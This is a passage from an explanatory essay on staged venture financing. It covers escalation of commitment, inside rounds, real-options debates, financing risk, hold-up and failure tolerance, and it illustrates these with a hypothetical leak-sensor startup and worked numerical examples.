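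Selection may also inflate the early result, because a company that receives several early payments has already passed several tests. But selection alone would tend to make companies with many rounds look better at any age, so it can't easily explain why the sign changes.

### When venture-backed companies fail

Using 25 years of data, Puri and Zarutskie (2012), in *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, found that venture-backed companies had a lower cumulative failure rate than similar companies without venture investors, mostly because fewer of them failed in the first years after they received venture money. One might expect the reverse if investors used staging to stop weak companies quickly.

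The cash probably explains part of this. Pipewright's first round lasted twenty months, and a company with money in the bank can keep paying its staff even if its product has no future. An ordinary small firm that loses its main customer may have to close within weeks. If investors decide whether to continue only when the cash runs out, few companies will fail before then. Venture funds may also choose companies that are stronger from the start.

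These results seem to conflict with the census comparison by Kerr and colleagues, in which more venture-backed companies than matched firms had shut down by 2007. The two studies cover different years, match companies differently, and may not count the same events as failures. For example, a company can disappear as a separate business without having failed if a larger firm buys and absorbs it. Kerr and colleagues also followed companies for ten to twenty-one years, well past the early period in which Puri and Zarutskie found most of the advantage.

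The size of failed companies is another clue to how quickly investors stop funding them. Puri and Zarutskie found that venture-backed companies, both failures and successes, grew larger than matched companies but were no more profitable at exit. If investors had stopped funding the failures after a small test, those companies would probably have stayed small. Many apparently spent enough to build a sizeable business before their funding stopped.

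But part of the gap in size existed from the beginning. Another version of the study, *On the Lifecycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, reports that venture investors typically choose young firms that already operate on a large scale. Using more recent census data, Ando (2025) found in *Dynamics of High-Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists* that venture-backed firms increase their staff and payroll much more than firms with other sources of finance, but need large investments up front. Staging does less to limit an investor's losses when a business has to spend heavily before anyone can judge it.

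### How often investors stop

In the cloud computing study by Ewens and colleagues, 57 percent of startups later raised more money or ended in a sale or listing. The other 43 percent did neither, which gives a rough estimate of how many companies stop after one round. Ewens and colleagues count 51 percent of the startups as failures, so at least 8 percent got past the first round or found a buyer and still failed.

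The first decision on whether to continue funding therefore seems to remove a large share of the companies that will eventually fail. The figures don't distinguish companies that investors refused from those whose founders gave up or no longer needed money. They also don't show how many of the rejected companies would have succeeded with another payment.

Investors also commonly give up on a company by selling it for less than they put in. Such a sale isn't counted as a closure, so it can appear in a list of "exits" alongside successes. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 2011 book by Andrew Metrick and Ayako Yasuda, which found that first-round investors failed to recover their money in 38 percent of acquisitions, and second-round investors in 46 percent. Bernstein and colleagues therefore counted a sale as a success only if the price was above $25 million.

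## Why investors keep funding ventures they should stop

Investors who drop many companies after one round may still hold on to others for too long. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, studied this in the American venture industry, using interviews about how firms make decisions and then data on investments between 1989 and 2004. She found that the more rounds a venture firm takes part in, the less likely it is to stop funding a company, even though expected returns fall from round to round. Psychologists and management researchers call continuing to fund a failing course of action escalation of commitment.

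### How to tell that investors stop too late

A funding database doesn't show which companies an investor should have dropped, so Guler compared how the rates at which investors stopped funding companies and companies succeeded changed as the number of rounds rose. Investors who respond to what they learn should stop more often as success becomes less likely.

In Guler's data, firms dropped a smaller share of the companies they had funded more times. We would expect the opposite if those companies were less likely to succeed. For example, suppose that 20 percent of the companies a firm has funded twice succeed in the following year, and the firm drops another 20 percent. If only 10 percent of those it has funded four times succeed, we would expect it to drop more than 20 percent of them.

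Guler counted a firm as having stopped funding a company when it took part in none of the company's later rounds, and dated the decision to the first round it missed. Companies received about four rounds on average, but each firm took part in only about two, so the finding about late rounds depends on a minority of long relationships. She also didn't count a bankruptcy as a decision to stop, which could make late stops look rarer than they were if companies with many rounds often went bankrupt.

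A European study, *Escalation of Commitment in Venture Capital Decision Making* (Devigne, Manigart and Wright, 2016), found the same pattern. It followed 684 technology companies in seven countries that first received venture capital between 1994 and 2004. With each additional funding round, a company became less likely to succeed, and an investor became less likely to stop funding it. The study counted bankruptcies as failures, along with two thirds of the sales to other firms or buyout investors, because those companies' accounts suggested a sale at a nominal price.

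One reason may be that failure is harder to recognize than success. In *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (2007), Guler reports that differences between venture firms, such as their experience in a company's industry, helped explain how they treated unsuccessful companies but not successful ones. She concludes that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of success.

### Pressure from colleagues, co-investors and backers

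Usually, one or two investment managers look after each company, and a committee of the venture firm must approve every further payment. The committee is meant to correct for the managers' attachment to founders they have worked with for years. Guler concludes that politics inside the firm may undermine this safeguard. *Venture Capitalists may not be so good at stopping failing projects* (McGrath, 2007) summarises the motives as political agendas, the wish to look good in front of colleagues, reluctance to admit defeat and too much weight on money already spent. A partner may also hesitate to vote against a colleague's company if a company she manages comes before the committee next month.

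The European data offer little evidence that past spending alone drives these decisions. Devigne and colleagues found that the amount a firm had already invested did not significantly affect whether it stopped funding a venture, once they controlled for the number of rounds and other differences.

Co-investors can use the contract to press an investor to keep funding a company. Under a pay-to-play clause, an investor who skips a round loses some of its rights or an unusually large part of its stake. Suppose two funds have each put $5 million into a company for preferred shares, and selling the company today for $8 million would give each fund $4 million. The founders ask for another $1 million, which would not change the sale price. Under the clause, a fund that doesn't pay has its preferred shares converted to common shares, which are paid last.

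| What the funds do | First fund's proceeds, less new payment | Second fund's proceeds, less new payment |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse, and the company is sold now | $4 million | $4 million |
| Each pays half | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Only the second fund pays | Less than $2 million | $5 million |

Both funds would do best if neither paid. But if the first refuses, the second can gain by paying alone, because it then collects $6 million before the common shareholders receive anything. Each fund therefore pays its half to protect itself, and together they spend $1 million and gain nothing.

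Guler also describes a norm in the industry that investors should stand by their companies when things get difficult. Zhelyazkov and Gulati (2016), in *After the Break-Up*, measured what happens to firms that don't. They used data on American venture investments from 1985 to 2008 and counted a firm as withdrawing when it permanently disappeared from a company's investors. According to a summary by HKUST (2017), Zhelyazkov's university, withdrawal had three costs:

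- Firms were less likely to invest again with a partner that had abandoned them or their other partners.
- Firms that had withdrawn from a larger share of their past investments were less likely to be chosen as partners by anyone.
- Firms that had worked with the abandoned investors also tended to avoid the one that left, even after the researchers accounted for its general record.

The third result suggests that abandoned investors complain to the people they know. Venture firms depend on one another for invitations to invest, so a firm may lose future deals by leaving a bad one. Similarly, Cabral, Kumar and Park (2024) report that startups and other investors tend to avoid the venture arms of large companies that have been unreliable.

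The last source of pressure Guler identifies is the limited partners, who supply the fund's money. This pressure may be linked to the timing of fundraising. Closing a company turns a possible loss into a certain one, perhaps just when the managers are raising their next fund. A small investment that keeps the company alive for another year can postpone that loss until the managers have raised the new fund. The limited partners may prefer to hear about losses early, but they can't easily punish a manager for a loss they don't yet know about.

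Guler's data establish the pattern more firmly than its causes. She writes that these pressures "may influence" decisions.

### Which investors stop more readily

If attachment and local reputation keep investors in failing companies, foreign investors should find it easier to leave. Devigne and colleagues tested this by comparing domestic venture firms, foreign firms investing from their head office, and foreign firms investing through a local branch.

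| | Domestic | Foreign, from head office | Foreign, through a local branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance from the company | 75 km | 1,091 km | 81 km |
| Companies the median investor had backed before | 4 | 17 | 78 |
| Share of investments as lead investor | 62% | 40% | 56% |
| Investments that failed after the investor stayed and a co-investor left | 50% | 36% | 30% |

Domestic investors who stayed after a partner left were more likely to be backing a venture that failed. As domestic investors joined more rounds, they became less likely to succeed and less likely to stop funding. Foreign investors operating from head office became more likely to succeed as they joined more rounds, and their rate of stopping showed no clear change.

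Devigne and colleagues conclude that foreign investors stop more rationally. Yet when they analysed all the investors together, the rate of stopping changed with the number of rounds in much the same way for each group. The groups differed in how well the companies they kept funding turned out. Foreign investors may have been better at choosing which companies to drop, or they may have started with better companies. The median foreign investor operating from head office joined in a company's second round, after others had tested it. The main results held among investors who had joined in the first round, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

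More direct evidence comes from *Cross-Border Investments and Venture Capital Exits in Europe*, which found that investor groups with foreign members were more likely to write off an unsuccessful company or sell it back to its founders, and did so sooner.

The branches were about as close to their companies as domestic investors were, so physical distance can't explain why their results differed. Devigne and colleagues suggest that the investment committee explains the difference, because head-office executives who don't know the founders sit on it beside local managers. However, they didn't observe any committee meetings, and the branches belonged to far more experienced firms.

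*Pulling the Plug* (2018) found that venture firms differ in their tendency to end failing investments, and that those better at it performed better. This may be partly because successful firms find it easier to stop, as they have plenty of other companies to fund and can risk offending a few partners.

### What a newcomer's price reveals

A firm can also get a fresh judgment by asking a new investor to join the next round. The new investor has no earlier decision to defend and loses nothing by declining. If it invests, it must also name a price.

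Suppose a company will close unless it gets another $1 million. If the money would make it worth $2 million on average, a new investor can break even by paying $1 million for half the shares. If the company would be worth only $900,000, the investor would lose money even by getting all the shares. A new investor who understands the company will therefore make an offer only if the company would be worth more than the new funding it needs, regardless of how much it has already spent.

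Existing investors might not apply this test to themselves. They can fund an inside round, which includes no new investors, and set the price without an outsider's agreement.

*Inside Rounds and VC Returns* (Ewens, Rhodes-Kropf and Strebulaev, 2015) found that companies failed more often and went public less often after inside rounds, which are funded only by existing investors, than after rounds with new investors. Inside rounds also returned less cash for each dollar invested. The researchers considered whether escalation of commitment, mismeasured returns or too little capital could explain the difference, and reported that a strong relationship remained.

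The lower return suggests that insiders paid too much for their new shares. Shares in a weak company should be cheap, so at a fair price investors would earn a similar return on average despite the extra failures. The higher failure rate doesn't by itself show that the insiders made a mistake, because outsiders presumably turned down many of these companies.

However, they could have had a good reason to pay. In the example above, suppose the company would be worth $2 million after the payment and a fund already owns 40 percent of it. The fund supplies the $1 million itself and, to avoid a dispute with the founders, accepts only a quarter of the company in return. Those new shares are worth $500,000, half what they cost. But the fund's old shares, now diluted to 30 percent of the company, are worth $600,000 instead of nothing. The payment was worth making because the fund spent $1 million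 and ended up with shares worth $1.1 million.

Broughman and Fried (2012), in *Do VCs use inside rounds to dilute founders?*, examined Silicon Valley startups and found little sign that investors used inside rounds to take shares from founders at an artificially low price. These rounds, in which only existing investors participate, mostly funded startups that couldn't raise money from new investors.

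Inside rounds may also mean something different today. Walk (2021) argues in *'Inside Rounds' Used to Be Bad* that investors' attitudes changed in 2014, when Facebook bought WhatsApp for $19 billion. The venture firm Sequoia had quietly put more than $50 million into WhatsApp in two inside rounds. Before then, Walk writes, people saw an inside round as funding of last resort. Afterwards, they also asked why insiders would let anyone else invest in a good company. So an inside round is a clearer warning if the company looked for new investors and found none than if the insiders never let it look.

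Another weakness of the check is that new investors often copy the existing investors' refusal instead of judging for themselves. AVC's *On Getting An Outside Lead* warns that when an investor known for offering to lead inside rounds doesn't offer, that alone can make it harder for the founders to raise money.

### Goals that move after each disappointment

All these investors at least face a clear choice between paying and stopping. Adner and Levinthal (2004) argue in *What Is Not a Real Option* that the choice is unclear in many new ventures, and that the right to stop then loses much of its value.

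In financial markets, an investor can pay for an option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. The holder can't improve the share, can see its market price, and loses the right on that date. A new venture often differs in all three ways, because the team works to change the result, nobody quotes a reliable price, and no date forces a decision.

A team can also change its goal. Adner and Levinthal point out that no result can prove a project will fail, though some can prove it will succeed. A missed target shows only that this team did not reach it with the time and money it had. The team might reach it with more money, or the product might suit other customers.

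After Pipewright's sensor missed half the leaks in plastic pipe, for example, the founders could propose selling it to cities with metal pipes. If those cities didn't buy it, the founders could try factories, then gas companies. Each proposal might be reasonable and use something the founders had learned from the last failure, but an investor who always accepts the next proposal never stops funding the company.

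In the earlier example of the $11 million project, the fully revealing test was worth $8.9 million because the investor stopped after bad news, which came nine times out of ten. Suppose instead that after bad news the founders always find a new goal, the investor always pays the $11 million, and the new goals never work. The 90 percent chance of losing $11 million costs $9.9 million on average, so the project is worth minus $1 million before the cost of the test, the same as without a test. With a $2 million test, the investor loses money overall if it keeps funding the project after more than about 70 percent of bad results.

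The new goals in this example are worthless by assumption. A real change of plan may deserve the money, but it should have to pass the same test as a new project.

Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the technical goal, the market and the deadline in advance, and to limit the team's power to change them. They acknowledge that a firm with such rigid rules will throw away discoveries no one expected when the project began.

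In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, a reply in the same issue of the journal, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that a stopping rule written at the start contains only what people knew then. Learning is much of what a firm pays for in an uncertain project, so the rule should change as the firm learns. They add that stopping is only one of the choices that make a staged project valuable, because a firm can also enlarge the project, shrink it or put it to another use.

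They also deny that firms need rigid rules to stop projects. They list other practices that help, such as having different people start and evaluate projects, publicly announcing a spending limit and making failure less threatening to those involved. In one of their examples, a corporate team planned to spend heavily on Bluetooth services in public places because it assumed that millions of people would soon own suitable devices. McGrath persuaded the team to start with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it was. The firm later stopped running the project as a separate venture and folded it into an existing business, which was easier because the firm had spent little.

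In *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal reply that their critics treat the conflict between efficient stopping and exploration as a problem of how well firms carry out the method. Adner and Levinthal argue that a firm that makes stopping efficient has to give up some of the benefits of exploring, however well it manages its projects.

The main disagreement is about whether people will stop if they can revise the rules. Guler's results favour Adner and Levinthal, who doubt it. Venture investors have experience, a financial interest in stopping and repeated chances to do so, yet they still seem to keep funding ventures they should stop. McGrath called the study "sobering" for people who, like her, had recommended shutting down projects that miss their goals. The reply to Adner and Levinthal had named venture capital as a field where funding agreements include explicit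 criteria, but Kaplan and Stromberg found that most American rounds have none.

Writing down a stopping rule may not be enough either. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* reports controlled experiments in which senior executives showed a strong bias towards continuing with failed products. The bias did not shrink much when they had better information, or when they had committed at launch to their own decision rule. The executives managed new products, so the result may not fully apply to investors. But it suggests that someone other than the person who started the project should apply the rule.

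Staged payment solves part of the problem Adner and Levinthal describe. A company's research department can continue a project without anyone deciding that it should, whereas investors in a staged venture have to make a decision whenever the cash runs out. Founders can still propose a new goal at that point, however.

### When paying again is the right decision

An investor deciding whether to keep funding a venture should ignore the money already spent, which is lost either way, and weigh the cost of the next payment against its likely return. The venture investor Fred Wilson gives this advice in AVC's *MBA Mondays Reblog* and adds that most payments his firm made to protect an earlier investment turned out marginal or bad.

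The same rule can justify continuing to fund a project that has gone badly. Suppose a company needs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of being worth $60 million. It is worth $12 million on average, so the investor starts funding it. After $9 million, bad news cuts the chance to 10 percent, which makes the company worth $6 million on average. The investor would not have started at those odds, but finishing costs only $1 million, so continuing gains $5 million on average. If the bad news also raised the remaining cost to $7 million, the investor should stop.

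An investor can do better by finishing a poor project than by stopping it, because the money already spent can't be recovered and the expected return may exceed the remaining cost. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) calls this "rational escalation". The bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model finishes poor projects for the same reason.

A falling chance of success therefore doesn't prove that investors are irrational. Devigne and colleagues compared the rate of success with the rate of stopping, but had no data on how much more money each company needed. If late payments were usually small final ones, much of the apparent escalation could have been sensible. They also measured how soon companies succeeded as well as how many did, so a merely slow company could look like a poor one.

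That defence fits a last payment to finish a product better than it fits a typical late round. Venture rounds tend to grow as a company does, and Pipewright's second round was almost three times as large as its first. An investor asked to fund a round that much larger can't argue that the work is nearly paid for.

Continuing to fund a struggling venture can also be worthwhile when the investor expects to learn more soon, or when the bad news is unreliable. McGrath and colleagues note that firms keep underperforming investments longer than a simple comparison of costs and returns would justify, and that the value of keeping a choice open can make this reasonable. *Toward a behavioral theory of real options* presents a model with noisy interim results and finds that, under some conditions, greater uncertainty makes committing to a path better than staying flexible.

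Investors also have a reputational reason to keep funding weak companies. Wilson says his firm had given every company it seeded at least one more round, including a few it expected to be poor investments. The firm deliberately kept those payments small. He explains that investors who drop most of their companies stop hearing about good ones. HKUST's summary of Zhelyazkov and Gulati's study likewise suggests that firms may deliberately fund weak companies to protect their relationships.

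Continuing to fund a weak company can be rational for a fund's managers and still be a bad use of its investors' money. Those investors, the limited partners, bear most of the loss, while much of the benefit comes as invitations to later deals. The managers may make those deals through their next fund, in which case the current limited partners gain from them only if they also invest in that fund.

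## How staging stops ventures that deserved to continue

An investor who pays in stages can stop a good project. In Bergemann and Hege's model of a search, this happens because the founder's share of a success leaves the investor too little. A good project can also lose its funding because of unrelated events.

Suppose Pipewright's street trial goes well, but the stock market crashes in the same month and venture funds stop making new investments. Four months later the company runs out of cash and closes, even though its sensor works. Investors call this financing risk, the risk that a project with good interim results can't raise money for its next stage. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, quote an October 2008 email in which Douglas Leone, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told a colleague that any company without at least a year of cash was in trouble.

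### What financing risk does to an early test

In the $11 million example, the first experiment was worth $8.9 million because it gave the investor a 10 percent chance of holding a project worth $89 million. If there is a 30 percent chance that nobody will supply the $11 million even after a good result, the experiment is worth 10 percent × 70 percent × $89 million, or $6.2 million. An investor who would have paid $7 million for it now refuses, and the project never starts.

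In the notation of the earlier formula, let q be the chance that a project with good news receives its next payment. A project that the investor would stop after bad news is worth

g × q × (hV − Y) − X

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf point out that financing risk has the same effect as a less informative experiment. A good result is worth less if it may not lead to a second stage of funding.

The investor can remove the risk by handing over the $11 million and the cost of the experiment at the start. But founders who already have the money will probably keep spending it after a bad result. The investor would then spend $11 million, plus the cost of the experiment, to get back $10 million on average. For this project, removing the risk costs far more than accepting it.

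### Why investors refuse a sound company

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf show that investors' fear of scarce money can come true only if it lowers what the company is worth today. Otherwise, a company with good results should still find a rational investor if its next stage is worth more than it costs, regardless of market sentiment. In their model, the fear lowers the company's value by reducing the price a buyer would pay for it.

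Suppose a company needs $10 million a year. Each year it has a 20 percent chance of failing for good, a 50 percent chance of finding a buyer, and a 30 percent chance of settling nothing and needing another $10 million. A buyer pays $30 million in a good market. In a bad market a buyer pays only $10 million, because the company can't raise money anywhere else and has to accept. The market has an 80 percent chance of staying as it is from one year to the next, and the discount rate is 10 percent. (The model's authors use these values to draw their graphs. They are scaled down here and stated in dollars.)

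If investors expect one another to fund the company only in good markets, then after subtracting the cost of funding it, the company is worth $2.3 million in a good market and minus $3.5 million in a bad one. Every investor therefore refuses to fund it in a bad market, which confirms their expectation. If they had expected one another to keep funding it, no buyer could have exploited its lack of cash. The company would then have been worth $5 million in any market, and all of them would have been right to fund it.

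Only some companies depend on the market in this way, because investors always fund the strongest and never fund the weakest. In the example, investors would fund the company even in a bad market if rival buyers kept its price at $20 million. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore see competition among large firms to buy startups as protection against financing risk.

Having more money solves the problem only if the investor can fund the company indefinitely. A fund that holds $20 million for the company can afford a second payment, but in a bad market that payment is as much a losing investment for this fund as for any other. Paying $10 million a year indefinitely would take $100 million at a discount rate of 10 percent.

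A binding promise does help, because if the fund commits in a good market to pay for two years, a buyer who appears after the first year has to pay $30 million even if the market has since worsened. The table shows what the company is worth under three arrangements. The chance of finding a buyer stays at 50 percent throughout, and the chance of settling nothing makes up the rest.

| Chance of failing each year | Fund pays one year at a time | Fund promises two years but keeps the second payment if the company fails | Fund promises two years and pays even if the company fails |
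|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.6 million | $4.1 million | $3.2 million |
| 20% | $2.3 million | $4.0 million | $2.1 million |
| 40% | $2.0 million | $3.7 million | $0.1 million |

The promise is valuable at every level of risk if the contract releases the fund from it when the company fails. Without that release, the founders spend the second $10 million on a project that has already failed. The promise is then still worth making for the safest company in the table, but it destroys nearly all the value of the riskiest. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compare a coal power plant with a refinery for a new biofuel. Engineers know how to build the coal plant, so investors can commit all the money at the start. The refinery needs pilot tests, and investors who paid for all of it in advance would lose the chance to stop after a bad result. The refinery's owners therefore have to raise money again at each stage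 and depend on market conditions at the time.

A tranche resembles the middle arrangement, because the investor must pay if the company reaches its milestone, even in a slump. But tranches rarely cover more than one future payment, and very novel projects, which most need this protection, are the least able to get it because their planners often can't define a clear milestone.

The model also predicts that in bad times investors will fund fewer companies but give each one more money relative to its spending. Anecdotes from 2009 fit this prediction. Some investors reportedly agreed to fund a company only if it took several years' worth of cash, so that it would not have to raise money again soon.

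### Startups first funded in busy and quiet markets

If financing risk discourages investors from funding experimental projects, we would expect them to fund more of these projects when money is plentiful. More projects would then fail, but those that succeeded would be unusually valuable, as in the cloud computing study. If investors were merely being careless, there would be more failures without the unusually valuable successes.

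The evidence partly supports the first account. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, found that startups first funded in busy markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But among startups that went public, those first funded in busy markets had higher valuations on the day they listed, more patents, and more citations to those patents.

An earlier version of the study, *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2011), gives detailed figures, though they may differ from the published ones. It covers 14,667 American startups that received their first early-stage money between 1980 and 2004, of which 10 percent went public. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf measured how busy the market was by counting the other startups that received their first money in the same quarter. They controlled for industry and broad time period and, when comparing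 valuations, for the level of the Nasdaq index on the day of listing.

When 135 more startups than usual (one standard deviation) received first funding in a quarter, each was about 20 percent less likely to go public, with a chance of roughly 8 percent instead of 10. Those that did go public were worth about 6 percent more, or $232 million instead of $219 million. Among companies that went public, those funded in busy markets applied for patents at a 20 percent higher rate in their first three years. The evidence that other inventors cited these patents more often was weak in this version, but stronger for companies backed by the most experienced investors.

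These figures suggest that the larger successes in busy markets did not make up for the extra failures. A 10 percent chance of $219 million is worth about $22 million, while the 8 percent chance of $232 million in busy markets is worth less than $19 million. This calculation leaves out companies sold to other firms and any growth after listing. The researchers think it likely that investors in busy markets fund some worse projects as well as more innovative ones.

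The pattern also appeared when the researchers compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet markets, and when they looked only at the 250 most active investors, so newcomers to venture capital did not cause it.

New technology could still explain this pattern, by both attracting money and producing risky startups. To separate the effect of money from that of technology, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at money that arrived for another reason. When many venture-backed companies go public, their investors can raise new funds, which they start to spend two or three years later. The researchers therefore used the number of such listings nine to twelve quarters earlier to predict how busy the market would be. Startups funded with this money showed the same pattern more strongly. The method assumes that the earlier listings are connected to the later startups only through this money. A technology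 boom lasting longer than three years could break that assumption by producing both.

All this evidence concerns which startups receive a first payment. It supports the idea that investors avoid experimental projects when they expect money to be scarce, but it doesn't show how many healthy companies failed because a second payment never came. To learn that, a researcher needs companies whose prospects stayed the same while their investors lost money elsewhere. For example, a medical device startup had no direct stake in internet advertising, but its investor may have lost heavily in the internet crash of 2000. If such startups lost their funding more often than similar ones with luckier investors, their own results could not explain the difference.

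### When the current investor sets the price

Even a company that can find money for its next stage can suffer from hold-up, in which the current fund uses its power over the next payment to take much of the founders' gain. Founders who expect this put in less effort, which can cost the investors money too.

Suppose Pipewright's founders could raise the company's final value from $10 million to $14 million by doing extra work during the first round. The effort would be as much of a burden to them as losing $1 million. They can expect to keep 36 percent of the company after a fairly priced second round, but only 20 percent if the fund dictates the terms.

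| | Fairly priced second round | Fund dictates the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' gain from the extra $4 million | $1.4 million | $0.8 million |
| Do they put in the extra work? | Yes | No |
| Final value of the company | $14 million | $10 million |
| Investors' part | $9 million | $8 million |

The investors would be $1 million better off if the fund could credibly promise the founders a fair price. But once the founders have done the work, the fund could dictate terms that would give the investors 80 percent of $14 million, or $11.2 million. The founders know this, so they don't believe the promise.

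Fluck and colleagues modeled this problem with two payments, where the founder chooses how hard to work before and after the second. They solved the equations by computer for many combinations of risk, cost and reward, because the equations have no simple solution. They compared a single investor who pays in stages and dictates the later terms with one who pays everything at the start and lets the founder decide whether to continue.

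Paying everything at the start leads to waste, since the founder usually continues even when the odds are poor. But for a wide range of values, both the founder and the investor did better with full upfront funding than with staging. The founder worked harder because nobody could force worse terms on her later, and the extra work was worth more than the right to stop. The losses under staging were especially large, and in many cases a startup worth more than its cost could not be financed.

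The remedy in the model is to commit to bringing new investors into the second round on competitive terms. The first investor ends up with a smaller share but is better off than if it could dictate the terms, because the company is worth more. In the model, this arrangement always produces more value than providing all the money at the start, because it keeps the right to stop funding while removing most of the threat that the first investor will dictate terms. Lending the money instead of buying shares doesn't solve the problem, because the investor can still demand a high interest rate on the second loan.

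Under Admati and Pfleiderer's contract, the inside investor buys the same fraction of each round as it owns of the company. In this model, that contract no longer keeps the insider from exaggerating the company's value to new investors. A high price for the new shares leaves the founder with more of the company, so she works harder, and the insider shares in the gain. Fluck and colleagues found that, in some cases, the problem can be solved by requiring the insider to buy a larger fraction of the round the more highly it values the company.

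The results come from a simplified model, and the researchers acknowledge that other assumptions could change them. The remedy also depends on new investors, who are hard to find in a slump. Founders are then likely to face financing risk and hold-up together, because the current fund has the most power over the price when no other fund is investing.

### The case for tolerating bad results

A funder could respond to all these problems by promising to keep funding a project after a bad interim result, a policy economists call failure tolerance. The main argument for it is that people who fear losing their funding will avoid anything that might go badly at first.

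Suppose a researcher can use a familiar method with an 80 percent chance of a good interim result, or an untried one with a 20 percent chance. The untried method would be far more valuable if it worked. If her funder stops paying after any bad interim result, she is four times as likely to keep her funding with the familiar method, so she may choose it even when both she and the funder would gain more from the untried one.

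Manso (2011) studied how a funder should reward someone in this position, both midway and at the end. As Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf summarise his result, the best payments may be lenient after a bad interim result. Leniency weakens the researcher's reason to work hard, since she is less afraid of a poor showing, but encourages her to experiment. Several studies of companies and investors support the idea. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) lists Tian and Wang's *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* among those that found tolerance increased innovation.

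They accept these findings but argue that a funder committed to tolerance will choose different projects in the first place. The values below, which leave out the cost of the first stage, compare the $11 million project with a more conventional one that needs the same second payment.

| | Novel project | Conventional project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good interim result | 10% | 90% |
| Worth after a good result | $100 million | $20 million |
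| Worth after a bad result | Nothing | $10 million |
| Value if the funder stops after a bad result | $8.9 million | $8.1 million |
| Value if the funder always continues | −$1 million | $8 million |

Tolerance costs the funder $100,000 on average with the conventional project and $9.9 million with the novel one. Suppose each founder would give up $2 million to avoid being closed down after a bad result. A promise of tolerance is then worth $200,000 to the conventional founder, who has a 10 percent chance of needing it, and $1.8 million to the novel founder, who has a 90 percent chance. The conventional founder can pay for the promise by accepting a slightly smaller share, and both sides gain. The novel founder can't pay for it even by giving away the whole company. A tolerant funder therefore refuses the novel project, but a funder known for stopping quickly can accept it.

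Competition between funders can make this worse. If most founders have conventional projects and dislike being closed down, every funder may promise tolerance to attract them, leaving nobody to fund the novel ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf think this is more likely where failure carries a heavy stigma, as people believe it does in parts of Europe and in Japan. The situation may also sustain itself, because failure remains rare and shameful when few projects are closed.

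The argument depends on a funder having one policy for all its projects. A funder that could promise tolerance to founders of conventional projects and quick decisions to founders of novel ones would fund both. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf explain why this is difficult. An investor may want a reputation for standing by founders, which it would lose by closing some companies quickly. The venture firm Founders Fund, for example, stated in its manifesto that it had never removed a founder. In a large company, culture and bureaucracy affect every project, and laws that make it hard to dismiss staff affect every employer.

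An investor's readiness to stop projects can also keep novel ones from starting. A founder may not leave a safe job for $100,000 and a high chance of being closed down in six months, even if she would leave it for several million dollars. Suppose the novel project's first stage costs $2 million, which leaves $6.9 million of value for the investor and founder to share. If being closed down would cost the founder $2 million, her expected loss is $1.8 million, and they can easily agree on terms. If it would cost her $8 million, her expected loss is $7.2 million, and no division of the $6.9 million will persuade her to start.

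The dispute is therefore partly about how much early failure harms the people who run the projects. The less it harms them, the stronger the case for a funder who stops projects quickly. A funder might reduce the harm by, for instance, paying a founder's salary for some months after closing her project, which would cost much less than giving the project another $11 million.

### Separating better work from safer choices

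Funders' tolerance of failure may lead people to try bolder methods in projects that already have funding, but it may also lead funders to choose less bold projects. Economists call these effects the intensive and extensive margins. A study showing that tolerant funders' projects are more innovative doesn't refute the guillotine argument, because both effects can occur at once and the data don't include the projects those funders refused.

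Comparing types of investor gives some evidence on whether stopping projects early reduces innovation, but doesn't settle it. Venture investors stop early failures quickly and have still backed many radical innovations, while large corporations are known for stopping slowly and tend to make smaller improvements. But corporations also differ from startups in their staff, existing products and customers. Within venture capital, Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian report, in a study cited by Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, that the investment arms of corporations encourage more innovation than ordinary venture funds. These arms are thought to be more tolerant of failure, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suggest may also explain their lower returns.

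Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also mention work by Ewens and Fons-Rosen and by Cerqueiro and colleagues that gives initial support to both effects. They call for more research on which projects tolerant funders turn away.

A funder could measure how staging affects people's work by first choosing its projects, then drawing lots to decide which teams to promise money for the next stage, whatever their interim results. If the teams with the promise try more unfamiliar methods, the choice of projects can't explain the difference.

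Measuring the effect on funders' choices requires making the promise before they choose. Several selection panels could judge the same proposals, some knowing that they must pay for both stages and others that they can stop after the first. Outside experts would rate the novelty of every proposal beforehand. If the guillotine argument is right, the panels committed to both stages will pick less novel proposals.

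A third comparison would need to cover who applies. Founders with risky ideas may seek out tolerant funders, which would make those funders look more willing to take risks than their policy makes them. Researchers could detect this by announcing the two policies in different, randomly chosen regions and comparing the proposals they receive.

Judging either policy by final successes would be much harder. A project like the novel one above succeeds 1 percent of the time, so 200 of them would produce only about two successes, and luck could easily hide a large difference between the policies. Researchers would probably have to rely on the novelty of the proposals and the methods the teams tried, which they can observe within a year or two.

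## Grants paid in stages

Foundations and public agencies can also pay for a project in stages, but they give the money away instead of buying shares. A foundation that wanted cities to waste less water could have paid for Pipewright's sensor, chosen the milestones, and stopped paying if the prototype failed. But if the street trial then showed that the sensor missed half the leaks in plastic pipe, the foundation would have had less to guide its next decision than a venture fund would. No new investor would have priced the company, the foundation would have earned no more by choosing well than badly, and the engineers might have had nobody else to ask for money.

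### What a grant-maker has and what it lacks

| Part of venture financing | What a grant-maker can use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The right to withhold the next payment | The same right | The funder may not want to use it on a grantee with no other source of money |
| Milestones | The same | Grantees can choose easy goals or polish their results |
| A price set by a new investor | A ranking by outside experts, or an estimate of the good done per dollar | The experts lose nothing if they are wrong |
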